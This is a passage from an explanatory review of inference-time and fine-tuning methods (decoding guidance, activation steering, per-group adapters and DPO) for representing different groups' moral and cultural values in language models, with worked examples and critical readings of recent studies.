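The inference-time methods' lead is large for a test of 100 prompts, but they chose each reply from 64 drafts, and the fine-tuned model had one pass through its training data. The result shows that selecting among drafts can beat a modest amount of training on a weak model. It provides little evidence about larger models or more thorough training.

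It is also unclear how much the equilibrium contributed. A simpler rule, picking the answer with the best average result against the others, came within about three points of Best-of-Nash on all three datasets. Hosseini and colleagues explain that one answer beat every other in 73.8% of the sets of drafts they checked, so the methods had no reason to pick different answers. None of the data concerned moral questions or named groups, where cycles might be more or less common. Hosseini and colleagues also acknowledge that fine-tuning remains necessary when the base model almost never writes a good answer.

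### Guiding each token

Selecting whole answers becomes inefficient as answers grow longer. Suppose a reply has ten sentences, and each independently has a 0.3 chance of fitting the group's values. Four complete drafts will almost never include one that fits throughout. Generating four versions of each sentence and keeping the best requires the same amount of text, but produces a fully fitting reply about 6% of the time. Token-level guidance works in even smaller steps, adjusting the probabilities before the model picks each token.

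The ideal policy has an exact token-level form. If $c$ is the text so far and $t$ a possible next token, then

$$\pi^*(t \mid c) \propto \pi_0(t \mid c)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

where the average runs over all the ways in which the base model might finish the answer after $t$. Computing it would mean finishing the answer many times for every candidate token, so practical methods use an estimate.

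ARGS, an early method, applies an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text, but that model was trained to score complete answers. "She owes her mother" could continue with "everything" or "nothing", and the score can't reflect which one will follow. Controlled decoding trains a separate value model to predict the final reward from unfinished text. This is closer to the ideal, but a predicted average reward is still not the average in the formula. If a token leads to rewards of 0 and 1 equally often and $\beta$ is 0.5, the ideal multiplier is 4.19, while the average reward of 0.5 gives only 2.72. Such methods also usually score only the few most likely tokens, so they can't choose any others.

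*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ARGS with the paper's own value model. On Qwen3-1.7B, ARGS raised the score for handling harmful requests from −6.47 to −3.51, but lowered the score for following ordinary instructions from 1.81 to −9.57. The value model raised both, to 16.25 and 5.53. The scores come from an independent reward model and have no natural unit. The sizes of the differences should be read with some caution, because the test covered 100 prompts of each kind and the paper was comparing its own method with a rival. The drop on ordinary instructions is still good evidence that bad guidance can leave a model performing worse than it would with no guidance.

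The guiding model can be much smaller than the model it guides. *DeAL* (2024) trained three 125-million-parameter reward models, one on judgements of helpfulness, one on harmlessness and one on both, and used them to steer a 7-billion-parameter model. DeAL looks ahead to possible continuations when it scores a token. A developer could train a small reward model for each group in the same way.

One reward model can also cover many sets of priorities. Banerjee and colleagues trained theirs on five values (sensitivity, empathy, being non-judgemental, truthfulness and helpfulness), and the user supplies weights that add up to 1. At each token, the method multiplies the base model's probability for that token by the reward model's probability raised to the power $1/\beta$. Before this guidance step, it subtracts a "harm" direction from the base model's weights, so only the guidance is strictly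 an inference-time method. The five values describe good support for a distressed user, and weighting them may not capture a group's moral outlook.

Xia and Deng (2026) avoid training a reward model altogether in *SDA*. They run the model with and without an instruction and extend the difference:

$$\log P = \log P_2 + s\,(\log P_2 - \log P_1)$$

$P_1$ is the probability of a token without the instruction, $P_2$ is the probability with it, and $s$ is the strength. If an instruction raises the probability of "stay" from 0.3 to 0.4, a strength of 1 raises it further to about 0.51. Across eight open models, SDA's answers beat unadjusted ones more often than they lost to them, by 64.4 percentage points for helpfulness, 30 for honesty and 11.5 for harmlessness. GPT-4.1 both set the strength and judged the results, which may have inflated these margins. Xia and Deng didn't test group values, and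 SDA may represent them poorly. GPT-4o's political personas were already further apart than real conservatives and progressives, so amplifying the effect of a political label would increase that error.

### Steering only the uncertain tokens

Hu and colleagues argue that guidance at every token is wasteful and can damage the text. Their method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment, consults the value model only where the base model is unsure how to continue. It measures this uncertainty as the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

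$$E = -\sum_t p(t)\log p(t)$$

The method applies the reward-weighted formula when the entropy is above a threshold. Otherwise the base model continues by itself. Using entropy to decide when to steer worked better overall than steering at random positions, near the start of the reply, or where the model's attention reached far back in the text.

For nearly all the models tested, the best results came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering more brought no further gain and sometimes lowered quality. Steering about 20% was usually enough to match best-of-n with eight drafts, using roughly a quarter of the computation. With 20% to 40%, Qwen3 base models matched or beat the officially fine-tuned versions on most benchmarks. Llama 3 base models caught up on safety but stayed behind on helpfulness and honesty, partly because their text was less fluent and a value model can't supply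 a skill that the base model lacks.

These tests covered harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, and moral disagreement may be harder. The best entropy threshold was typically around 1.0, but entropy can't exceed 0.69 when only two next tokens are plausible, such as A for the boy and B for the man. The method would therefore leave the verdict unchanged even if the model were split evenly, and entropy is lower still when the model strongly favors its default answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects. To change verdicts, a developer would need to lower the threshold or rely on steering the reasoning that precedes the verdict.

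### Combining models trained for different aims

Multi-objective decoding starts with several fine-tuned models, so it belongs partly to each family. Shi and colleagues train one model for each objective and combine their probabilities as the text unfolds. If every model $\pi_i$ is the ideal policy for its own reward $r_i$, multiplying them gives the ideal policy for the mixed reward:

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta}$$

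The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and the developer can change them without further training. For the two groups who disagree about the daughter, equal weights again give 0.7 and 0.3.

The equation holds for complete answers, but Shi and colleagues apply it one token at a time and always take the most likely token. The method can therefore choose a promising token that leads to a poor ending. It also gives the same answer every time, so it can't reproduce a 65 to 35 split.

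In a test with Llama 2 models tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, combining the models during decoding earned 12.8% more reward than averaging their weights. Decoding generally did better on summaries than retraining a model for each mixture of objectives, but retraining did better at balancing harmlessness with humour. The decoding approach needs only one model per objective, but it assumes that every group's preferences are some mixture of those objectives.

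### Community models that advise a larger one

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) also uses specialised models, but they write comments for a larger model to read. Its community models were copies of Mistral-7B, each with an adapter trained on text from one source: left-wing, centrist or right-wing American news, or social media of the same three leanings. The larger model's weights stay fixed, and it uses the comments in one of three modes:

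- For Overton pluralism, every community model comments on the question, and the larger model summarises the comments in one reply.
- For steerable pluralism, the larger model picks the comment that best reflects the requested value or group, then answers with that comment in its prompt.
- For distributional pluralism, the larger model answers once for each comment, and the system averages the resulting probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population.

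The distributional mode averages policies, so opposed communities don't cancel out as they do under mixed rewards.

The larger models included Llama 2 and ChatGPT, which are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In the Overton mode, replies covered 68.5% more of the relevant values on average. In the steerable mode, ChatGPT's most common answer matched that of American demographic groups 56.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the best alternative. For Llama 2 13B, the rate rose from 45.6% to 50.8%. The gains were largest for political parties, which fits the political sources of the training text.

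On opinion questions from different countries, the distributional mode cut the Jensen-Shannon distance by 14.9% on average, with a 25.8% improvement for the United States but only 9.3% for Nigeria. For a Llama 2 13B model without alignment training, the distance from American opinion fell from 0.283 to 0.217, while the distance from Nigerian opinion rose from 0.274 to 0.296. On moral dilemmas, the system came 16.1% closer to its target than the best alternative, but that target assumed, without human data, that people split evenly on every ambiguous dilemma.

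On average, the larger model also included only 51.2% of the community models' comments in its final replies, and about a third of the sentences in those replies came from none of the comments. A community's view can therefore be left out of the final reply even if its model is well trained.

The design makes it easy to add a group. Adding a community model trained on descriptions of Asian culture reduced the distance from opinion in Japan and India by 5.2%. Adding one for African culture reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. Both additions had little effect on other countries. However, replacing all six media models with one model per continent increased Llama 2 13B's average distance from 0.299 to 0.319. Using both sets together reduced it to 0.277.

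## How can a model's internal activations be shifted towards a group's values?

A developer can also intervene between the prompt and the logits by changing the model's activations. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and 36 in Qwen3-4B. For each token, a layer takes in a long list of numbers, adds its own values to those numbers and passes the list on. The model computes its logits from the last layer's list. These lists are the activations and, unlike the model's weights, they change with the text. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs.

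### Building a vector from opposed answers

The usual recipe averages the differences between pairs of texts that express opposite values. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) pair each dilemma with two possible answers. In one dilemma, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones. Supporting the change is the secular answer, and opposing it is the traditional one. The model reads the dilemma once with each answer, and the developer records the activations at layer $\ell$. For $n$ dilemmas, the vector and its use are

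$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a^+_{i,\ell} - a^-_{i,\ell}\right), \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

Here $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the activations with the secular and the traditional answer, $h$ is the activation for a new question, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the shift. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model towards traditional answers.

Suppose a layer's activation had only two numbers. One dilemma gives (3, 2) with the secular answer and (1, 0) with the traditional one, and another gives (2, 1) and (0, 1). The differences are (2, 2) and (2, 0), so their mean, $v$, is (2, 1). If a new dilemma gives (−1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 0.5, adding $\alpha v$ changes the activation to (0, 0.5). If later layers use the first number as the logit gap between the secular and the traditional answer, the probability of the secular answer rises from 0.27 to 0.50. If the second number sets the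 logit gap for signing a petition, the probability of signing also rises, from 0.50 to 0.62, although the developer only wanted to change the model's view of tradition.

### Moving a model across a cultural map

Dang and colleagues steered three small models along two axes that researchers use to summarise the World Values Survey. The first, from traditional to secular-rational values, covers religion, authority and abortion. The second, from survival to self-expression, covers trust, security and homosexuality. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote dilemmas about family, work and law for ten survey questions. Dang and colleagues kept 600 of them, half for building steering vectors and half for testing.

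The vectors contain no information about any country. To represent India, for example, the researchers chose the $\alpha$ that brought the model closest to the average position of Indian respondents. They also tested a prompt with a written profile of an average respondent, with and without the vector. The table gives the distance from people's average position on the map, so lower is better.

| Country | Model | Unadjusted | Profile | Profile and vector |
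|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Qwen | 3.59 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| India | Gemma | 3.66 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| India | Llama | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Denmark | Qwen | 2.08 | 2.03 | 0.48 |
| Denmark | Gemma | 2.14 | 1.19 | 1.63 |
| Denmark | Llama | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.30 |

Adding the vector to the profile moved Qwen much closer to Denmark and Llama slightly closer, but it left Gemma further away than the profile alone did. Averaged over the four countries tested, including Denmark, Mexico and Vietnam, the vector and profile together worked better than the vector alone for every model. The comparison with the profile somewhat favours steering, because the researchers tuned $\alpha$ against the target and had nothing similar to tune in the prompt. The distances are between averages, so they don't measure whether a steered model reproduces disagreement within a country.

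It is also uncertain how well the dilemmas measure the survey's values. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both, their survey answers correlated significantly with their dilemma choices on six of the ten topics, and for one of those, trust, the correlation was negative.

The most serious failure was that steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. With vectors alone, the unintended movement was 72% to 81% as large as the intended movement. Dang and colleagues note that the two axes are also correlated among people (0.47 across countries), so some of this coupling may reflect real societies. But it is still a problem for a developer who wants to represent a country where religion and self-expression are both strong. Combining the vectors for the two axes may not help much, since both moved the models along nearly the same path. Raising $\alpha$ above about 0.6 brought little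 further movement and made the text less fluent.

### Learning a vector in a sparse space

The average difference between the activations for two sets of texts may not be the direction that best changes a model's answers. Each number in an activation also tends to contribute to many unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to separate, say, Moroccan norms from Egyptian ones. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by training the vector in a space where concepts are easier to separate.

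They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then converts it back. YaPO learns a vector $v$ in this longer list:

$$h' = \text{Dec}\big(\text{ReLU}(\text{Enc}(h) + \lambda v)\big) + \big[h - \text{Dec}(\text{Enc}(h))\big]$$

Enc produces the features, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and Dec converts the result back to an activation. The term in square brackets adds back what the autoencoder lost, so $h$ is unchanged when the strength $\lambda$ is zero.

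The training data pair a preferred answer $y_w$ with a rejected one $y_l$. Training adjusts $v$ to raise

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_v(y_w)}{P_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{P_v(y_l)}{P_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $P_v$ and $P_0$ are the model's probabilities with and without the vector, and $\sigma$ is the formula that turns a logit gap into a probability. On a random half of the steps, the method subtracts $v$ and swaps the two answers, so that the reversed vector learns to have the opposite effect. Only $v$ changes, so YaPO is an inference-time method even though it involves training.

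Bounhar and colleagues tested YaPO on questions about everyday norms in fifteen cultural contexts and five languages. They conclude that YaPO consistently outperforms both the unsteered model and BiPO, which learns an ordinary vector from the same kind of data. Their results for three Portuguese-speaking and four Arabic-speaking contexts are less clear. The table shows Gemma-2-2B's average results when the prompt names the country. Another language model scored the open-ended answers out of ten.

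| Method | Portuguese, multiple choice | Arabic, multiple choice | Portuguese, open | Arabic, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.2% | 21.7% | 5.79 | 3.07 |
| Averaged vector | 42.8% | 21.7% | 2.64 | 2.07 |
| Averaged sparse vector | 39.0% | 21.1% | 5.82 | 2.92 |
| BiPO | 31.2% | 23.9% | 6.15 | 3.21 |
| YaPO | 44.0% | 24.7% | 5.92 | 3.21 |

YaPO had the best multiple-choice averages, but BiPO gave better open-ended answers for all three Portuguese-speaking countries. The Arabic gains were small, with accuracy for Morocco rising from 12.6% to 14.0%. YaPO's advantage in stability is more convincing. Its training loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. YaPO also worked well at strengths of 1.5 or 2, whereas the averaged vectors often failed at strengths above 0.5.

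Gemini wrote the answers in this dataset, and the researchers then filtered them. The results therefore show that YaPO can learn fine distinctions between targets, but not that those targets match what Moroccans or Brazilians would say.

Replacing the generated answers with real ones could be difficult for a small community. In *COLD-Steer*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) estimate that current methods need 250 to 1,000 examples to learn a behaviour effectively. Their alternative calculates how one step of fine-tuning on a few examples would change the activations, then adds that change without updating the weights. They report up to 95% steering effectiveness with one-fiftieth as many examples as the best competing method.

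### Gating the path to an ethical framework

With all these methods, a developer can't tell from the strength setting how far the answers will move. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) instead lets the user ask for a mixture, such as 30% utilitarianism (judging acts by their consequences) and 70% deontology (judging them by duties and rules).

Their method, Convergent-Divergent Routing, relies on the two parts of a layer. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network with thousands of units then processes it. The method looks for layers where the two frameworks share heads but use different units:

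1. For each head, train a simple predictor of moral labels from the head's output. Do this separately for utilitarian and deontological questions, and keep the heads that predict well.
2. For each framework, find the feed-forward units whose weights align most closely with the model's output weights for its name, such as "deontology".
3. Mark a layer as a branch point if both frameworks share at least one head there and their sets of units overlap little.
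4. To suppress a framework, recompute the units that only it uses as if the shared heads had contributed nothing. Leave all other units alone.

The suppressed units still receive signals from other heads, so the method weakens one path instead of deleting it. Yuan and colleagues tested it on 495 dilemmas from the AmITheAsshole forum. The table shows the average probability that a model labeled its reasoning as utilitarian rather than deontological.

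| Model | Unadjusted | Deontology suppressed | Utilitarianism suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 58% | 89% | 16% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |

Yuan and colleagues describe Vicuna's response to suppressing deontology as milder, but it actually moved in the wrong direction, from 81% to 61%.

For mixtures, the method records activations while it suppresses each framework in turn, and extracts a utilitarian direction $u$ and a deontological direction $d$. With $a = d - u$, it then makes the smallest change that produces the requested weights $\alpha_U$ and $\alpha_D$:

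$$\Delta h = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\log(\alpha_D/\alpha_U) - a \cdot h}{\|a\|^2}\,a$$

The constant $k$ sets the scale. Suppose $k$ is 1, $u$ is (1, 0), $d$ is (0, 1) and the current activation is (2, 1), which corresponds to 73% utilitarianism. For a target of 30%, the logarithm is 0.85, $a \cdot h$ is −1 and $\|a\|^2$ is 2. The method therefore adds 0.92 times (−1, 1), which gives (1.08, 1.92), corresponding to 30%. The method would leave an activation already at 30% unchanged, whereas an ordinary steering vector would shift every activation by the same amount.

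On Llama, calibration's average result stayed within five percentage points of the target at every setting. When the target was 40% utilitarianism, calibration produced 41% and a prompt stating the weights produced 10%. When the target was 80%, calibration produced 83% and the prompt 99%. Calibration was less accurate on Vicuna, missing the 80% target by 14 points.

These percentages come from the model's choice between the words "utilitarianism" and "deontology" after "From a". The method picks feed-forward units by their link to those same words, so it could change the label more than the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues report that human evaluation also supports the method, which reduces this concern. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* gives another reason for caution: in 13 open models, the directions for six moral systems were distinct but could substitute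 for one another in their effects. The method is also untested on cultural groups, whose differences may not be between utilitarianism and deontology. For example, French and Japanese respondents could both judge the car dilemma by its consequences and still disagree about how much a young person's extra years should count.

### Layers, prompts and answer letters

The effect of steering depends heavily on which layer the developer adds the vector to. Dang and colleagues found that four neighbouring or nearly neighbouring layers in each model responded most. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) found that the best layer also changes with the task and the prompt. Their competition entry added language vectors to Qwen2.5-72B. They built each vector by subtracting the average activation for other languages from the average for the target language.

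On multiple-choice questions about local culture, the best layer to steer was the second with a prompt that named the region and the third with a generic prompt. For short written answers, the best layers were the eighth and seventh, respectively. The competition entry used layer 26, which had done best on the development questions. Steering raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points for any single region and lowered it for others. Random vectors had almost no effect, which suggests that the effect was specific to the language vectors, but it wasn't reliably useful. The results are better evidence that steering is sensitive to layers and prompts than of how well it can represent moral values, because the test covered knowledge, such as which sport Irish men most like to watch, and several Spanish-speaking regions shared one vector.

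A vector can also appear to change a model's values when it mainly changes which answer letter the model chooses. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors. A vector that encodes the meaning "expected" should steer the model towards whichever letter now has that meaning, while one that encodes the letter C should still steer it towards C.

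When the answer letters were assigned different meanings on the NormBank dataset, the vectors mostly still followed the original letters. Averaged over four models, they shifted the original letters' scores by 3.0 to 4.1 across five reassignments, and the intended meanings' scores by −1.0 to 2.2. On Social Chemistry 101, another dataset of social norms, the vectors followed the meanings more closely under all five reassignments. In Qwen, they also followed meaning more than letters in a fuller NormBank test that varied the order of the options and the symbols used for them. Removing the part of a vector that affected the letters didn't make it follow the meaning any better.

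This problem is less likely to affect Dang and colleagues' results, because they built their vectors from the text of the answers and randomised which value was option A and which was option B in the test. But multiple-choice scores can mislead in other ways. Gao and colleagues found that a published refusal vector greatly raised models' multiple-choice scores for refusal without making them refuse more in written replies. In Bounhar and colleagues' Portuguese tests, the averaged vector raised multiple-choice accuracy by 17 points but more than halved the score for open answers.

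### Access to the model

A developer has to read a model's activations to build a steering vector, and change them while the model runs to use it. A service that returns only text or token probabilities doesn't allow either, so outside developers can steer open-weight models but need the company that runs a closed model to provide this access. Steering small models can require only modest hardware. Dang and colleagues' experiments took about 18 hours of computing on graphics cards with 16 GB of memory.

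Some methods need access to more than activations. YaPO and COLD-Steer also need gradients, which measure how a small change inside the model would affect its output. YaPO also needs a sparse autoencoder for the particular model, and Bounhar and colleagues chose Gemma 2 partly because ready-made ones existed. Convergent-Divergent Routing requires control over individual heads and feed-forward units. Yuan and colleagues tested it only on models whose heads work separately, and they expect models whose heads share some computations to need a version that works on groups of heads.

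## How is a separate model trained for each group?

A developer who has a model's weights can also train the model to give a group's answers by default. The developer turns the group's recorded answers into training examples, fine-tunes the model on them, and loads the fine-tuned version whenever the model has to answer for that group.

### From survey answers to training examples

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$, and training adjusts the weights to lower

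$$L = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the part before it. The loss is high when the model gives the example's next token a low probability.

A survey reports the share of a group that chose each answer, so the developer has to decide which answer to put in each training example. Suppose 65% of a group say the daughter should take the job abroad and 35% say she should stay with her mother. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* used each group's most common answer as the target. For this question, the training data would contain only "go" and omit the minority's answer, so the loss would be lowest when the model answers "go" every time.

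Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, trained separate models for comparison with their own method, and drew the example answers at random in proportion to the group's shares. If $p$ is the model's probability of "go", the average loss is then

$$-0.65 \log p - 0.35 \log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.65, when the model answers "go" 65% of the time ($p = 0.65$), and it rises to 0.87 when the model answers "go" 90% of the time. A model can therefore learn the group's split from sampled answers, although a real model has to fit hundreds of questions at once and won't match the split on every one.

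### Training on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers, one that a person preferred ($y_w$) and one that the person rejected ($y_l$). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the reward-weighted policy and solve it for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

$Z$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley-Terry model turns the remaining difference into the probability that people prefer $y_w$, which gives the loss

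$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Per-group fine-tuning changes the model's weights, while YaPO uses the same objective to train a steering vector. The developer doesn't need a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

In this example, the base model outputs "go" with probability 0.7 and "stay" with probability 0.3, a group member prefers "stay", and $\beta$ is 0.5. Before training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_0$, so the difference in brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the two answers equally likely, the difference rises to 0.42 and the loss falls to 0.50. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the updates are largest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

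Like the reward-weighted policy, DPO adds a divided group's preference to the base model's lean. If 65% of members prefer "go" to "stay", the loss is lowest when the difference in brackets is 0.62 in favour of "go". With the same base model and $\beta$, a model that minimises the loss says "go" 89% of the time. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) proposes a variant, group distributional preference optimisation, which, as its name indicates, targets the distribution of preferences in a group.

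The content of the pairs seems to matter more than their language. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Jinnai in which a model trained with DPO on English data reflecting Japanese moral norms did better than one trained on Japanese data reflecting Western norms.

### Training an adapter

Both losses can change every weight in the model, but developers who need many versions usually train adapters. The standard kind comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A model's layers contain large tables of weights, called matrices, which multiply the activations. LoRA leaves a matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin ones:

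$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} BAx$$

Here $x$ is the input to the matrix, $h$ is the output, $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ sets the scale. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, the number of trained weights is the rank times the sum of the inputs and outputs:

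$$8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$$

That is 0.4% of the original matrix. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes it.

The saving comes from limiting how training can change the model's weights. At rank 1, every row of the change is a multiple of one row, and at rank 8, every row is a weighted sum of the same eight rows. Hu, Shen and colleagues found that these limited changes were enough to match full fine-tuning on tasks such as summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries. They didn't test moral views, which may need more complex changes.

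The developer can keep the adapter separate or add $BA$ to $W_0$ and store the sum. To switch the stored sum to another group, the developer subtracts the current group's $BA$ and adds the new group's. An adapter can't identify the user's group, so the system needs another way to choose which adapter to use. OpinionGPT, another project described in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, has eleven adapters for different demographic perspectives and lets the user choose one.

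### What the examples teach

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one rank-64 adapter for each of ten cultures, including Arabic, Bengali, Korean and Turkish. They drew on three sources: World Values Survey (WVS) answers, Wikipedia articles about a culture's history and customs, and NormAd, a collection of everyday situations illustrating social norms. They then used 68,607 labelled texts to test whether the adapters could recognise offensive texts in each culture's language.

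Their measure of cultural distinctiveness compares each culture's own adapter with the best of the ten:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

$M_{j,i}$ is the score of culture $j$'s adapter on culture $i$'s texts. If the Korean adapter scores 38 on Korean texts and the best of the ten adapters, the Turkish one, scores 40, Korea contributes 38/40 = 0.95. The table gives the averages for three models.

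| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| NormAd | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that narratives consistently improve distinctiveness over survey data alone, but only the combination of survey data and NormAd did so for all three models. Using all three sources did not improve Llama's score and lowered the scores of the other two models.

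A high score on this measure also doesn't prove that the adapters differ. Ten identical adapters would get a perfect 1.0, because each culture's own adapter would tie for best. A low score does show that some cultures' own adapters were not the best for them.

Adding NormAd to the survey training data raised Llama's average F1 score for recognising offensive texts from 29.6% to 40.9%. This score penalises both missed offensive texts and false alarms. Gemma gained less than one point and Qwen lost slightly. A plausible reason for Llama's improvement is that a scenario about respecting elders at a formal gathering shows how people behave, which a survey answer such as "family is very important" doesn't. But part of the benefit of fine-tuning may have little to do with culture. Survey training cut the share of Llama's unusable answers from 21% to 11%, so the adapters also made the model better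 at following instructions.

Narrow training data can damage other abilities too. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge in subjects such as biology and mathematics, Llama scored 45.4% without an adapter, 42.8% after survey training and 19.6% after training on NormAd alone. Gemma scored 8.1% after training on NormAd alone. After training on both NormAd and the survey, Llama scored 50.4% and Gemma 55.2%. Adilazuarda and colleagues suspect that the low scores mainly reflect a reduced ability to follow instructions, so the models may have retained the facts.

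A developer without enough text from a culture can generate some. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 70B act out conversations between two people in culturally adapted settings, such as a teahouse in Suzhou. They filtered the conversations with GPT-4, then used LoRA to train smaller models on them. The smaller models also learned to state the intention behind each turn, such as showing respect to someone older.

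The evaluation compared the models' answers with people's answers to 44 World Values Survey questions in China, Germany, Britain, Mexico and Japan, using Kullback-Leibler divergence (lower is closer). The average divergence fell from 0.601 to 0.511 for Llama 3.1 8B, hardly changed for Mistral 7B, and rose slightly for Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.482 to 0.488. The Llama result shows that generated conversations can bring a model closer to real survey answers. However, the conversations came from a larger model rather than from members of the group, so the smaller model can also learn the larger one's mistakes about the culture.

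### Training on individual decisions

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, used real decisions as training data. In an earlier study, 132 people had each compared 40 pairs of patients and chosen which patient in each pair should receive a single kidney, based on age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Dickerson and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on everyone's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in total, and tested whether the models could predict the last ten. They repeated this with a version of the data in which people could also choose to flip a coin. The table shows the percentage of decisions that each model predicted correctly.

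| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |

The gains are substantial for such a small dataset. Before training, the models chose the lighter drinker much less often than people did, and afterwards they came close to the human rate. But a decision tree, a simple program that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the patients' details, reached 77.6% on the two-option test after learning from the same decisions. The language models' wider knowledge therefore didn't help them predict these choices better than the tree did.

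Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the training examples describe the patients but not the person deciding. When two people would decide the same case differently, a single prediction can match only one of them. The test is also easier than a new moral question would be, because it uses another person's decisions on the same kind of case.

A more serious problem is that the trained models usually flipped a coin in the wrong cases. None of the models flipped a coin before training, and all did afterwards, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where people had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where people had flipped a coin. The models had learned that people are sometimes undecided, but not when. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that training may need to match the distribution of people's choices directly.

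They also point out that their participants come mainly from Western, educated and wealthy populations, and that the scenarios leave out the medical and legal constraints on real kidney allocation. Different wording could have changed the answers of both people and models.

### When an adapter shifts everyone's answers

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tested whether a developer could improve a model only for the groups it represents worst. The researchers divided survey respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education, which gave 63 groups with at least ten people each. They asked each model to answer 100 times as a member of each group, rating how important God is in their life on a scale from 1 to 10.

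The training data came from the five groups whose answers each model matched worst. These were all American for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, and all Chinese for Qwen3-4B. One LoRA adapter per model was trained on its five groups' most common answers to survey questions that were not about religion. Any improvement on the question about God would then have to come from something more general than memorised answers.

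The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match. Bielik improved for all five groups, by 16.8% on average. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, the distance fell from 3.3 steps to 2.6.

The same adapter made Bielik worse for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups, and the average distance for all 23 rose by 50.2%. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, the distance more than tripled, to 4.0 steps. For Slovak groups, the distance fell by 10.4%, probably because Slovaks and Americans give similar answers about God. After training, the five groups that Bielik matched worst were all Chinese.

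With Qwen, the training failed even for the groups it targeted. The distance rose for four of the five Chinese groups and stayed about the same for the fifth, while it fell for most American groups. The researchers suggest that Qwen may have been too small to learn the pattern, or that its earlier training had made it avoid low ratings for God.

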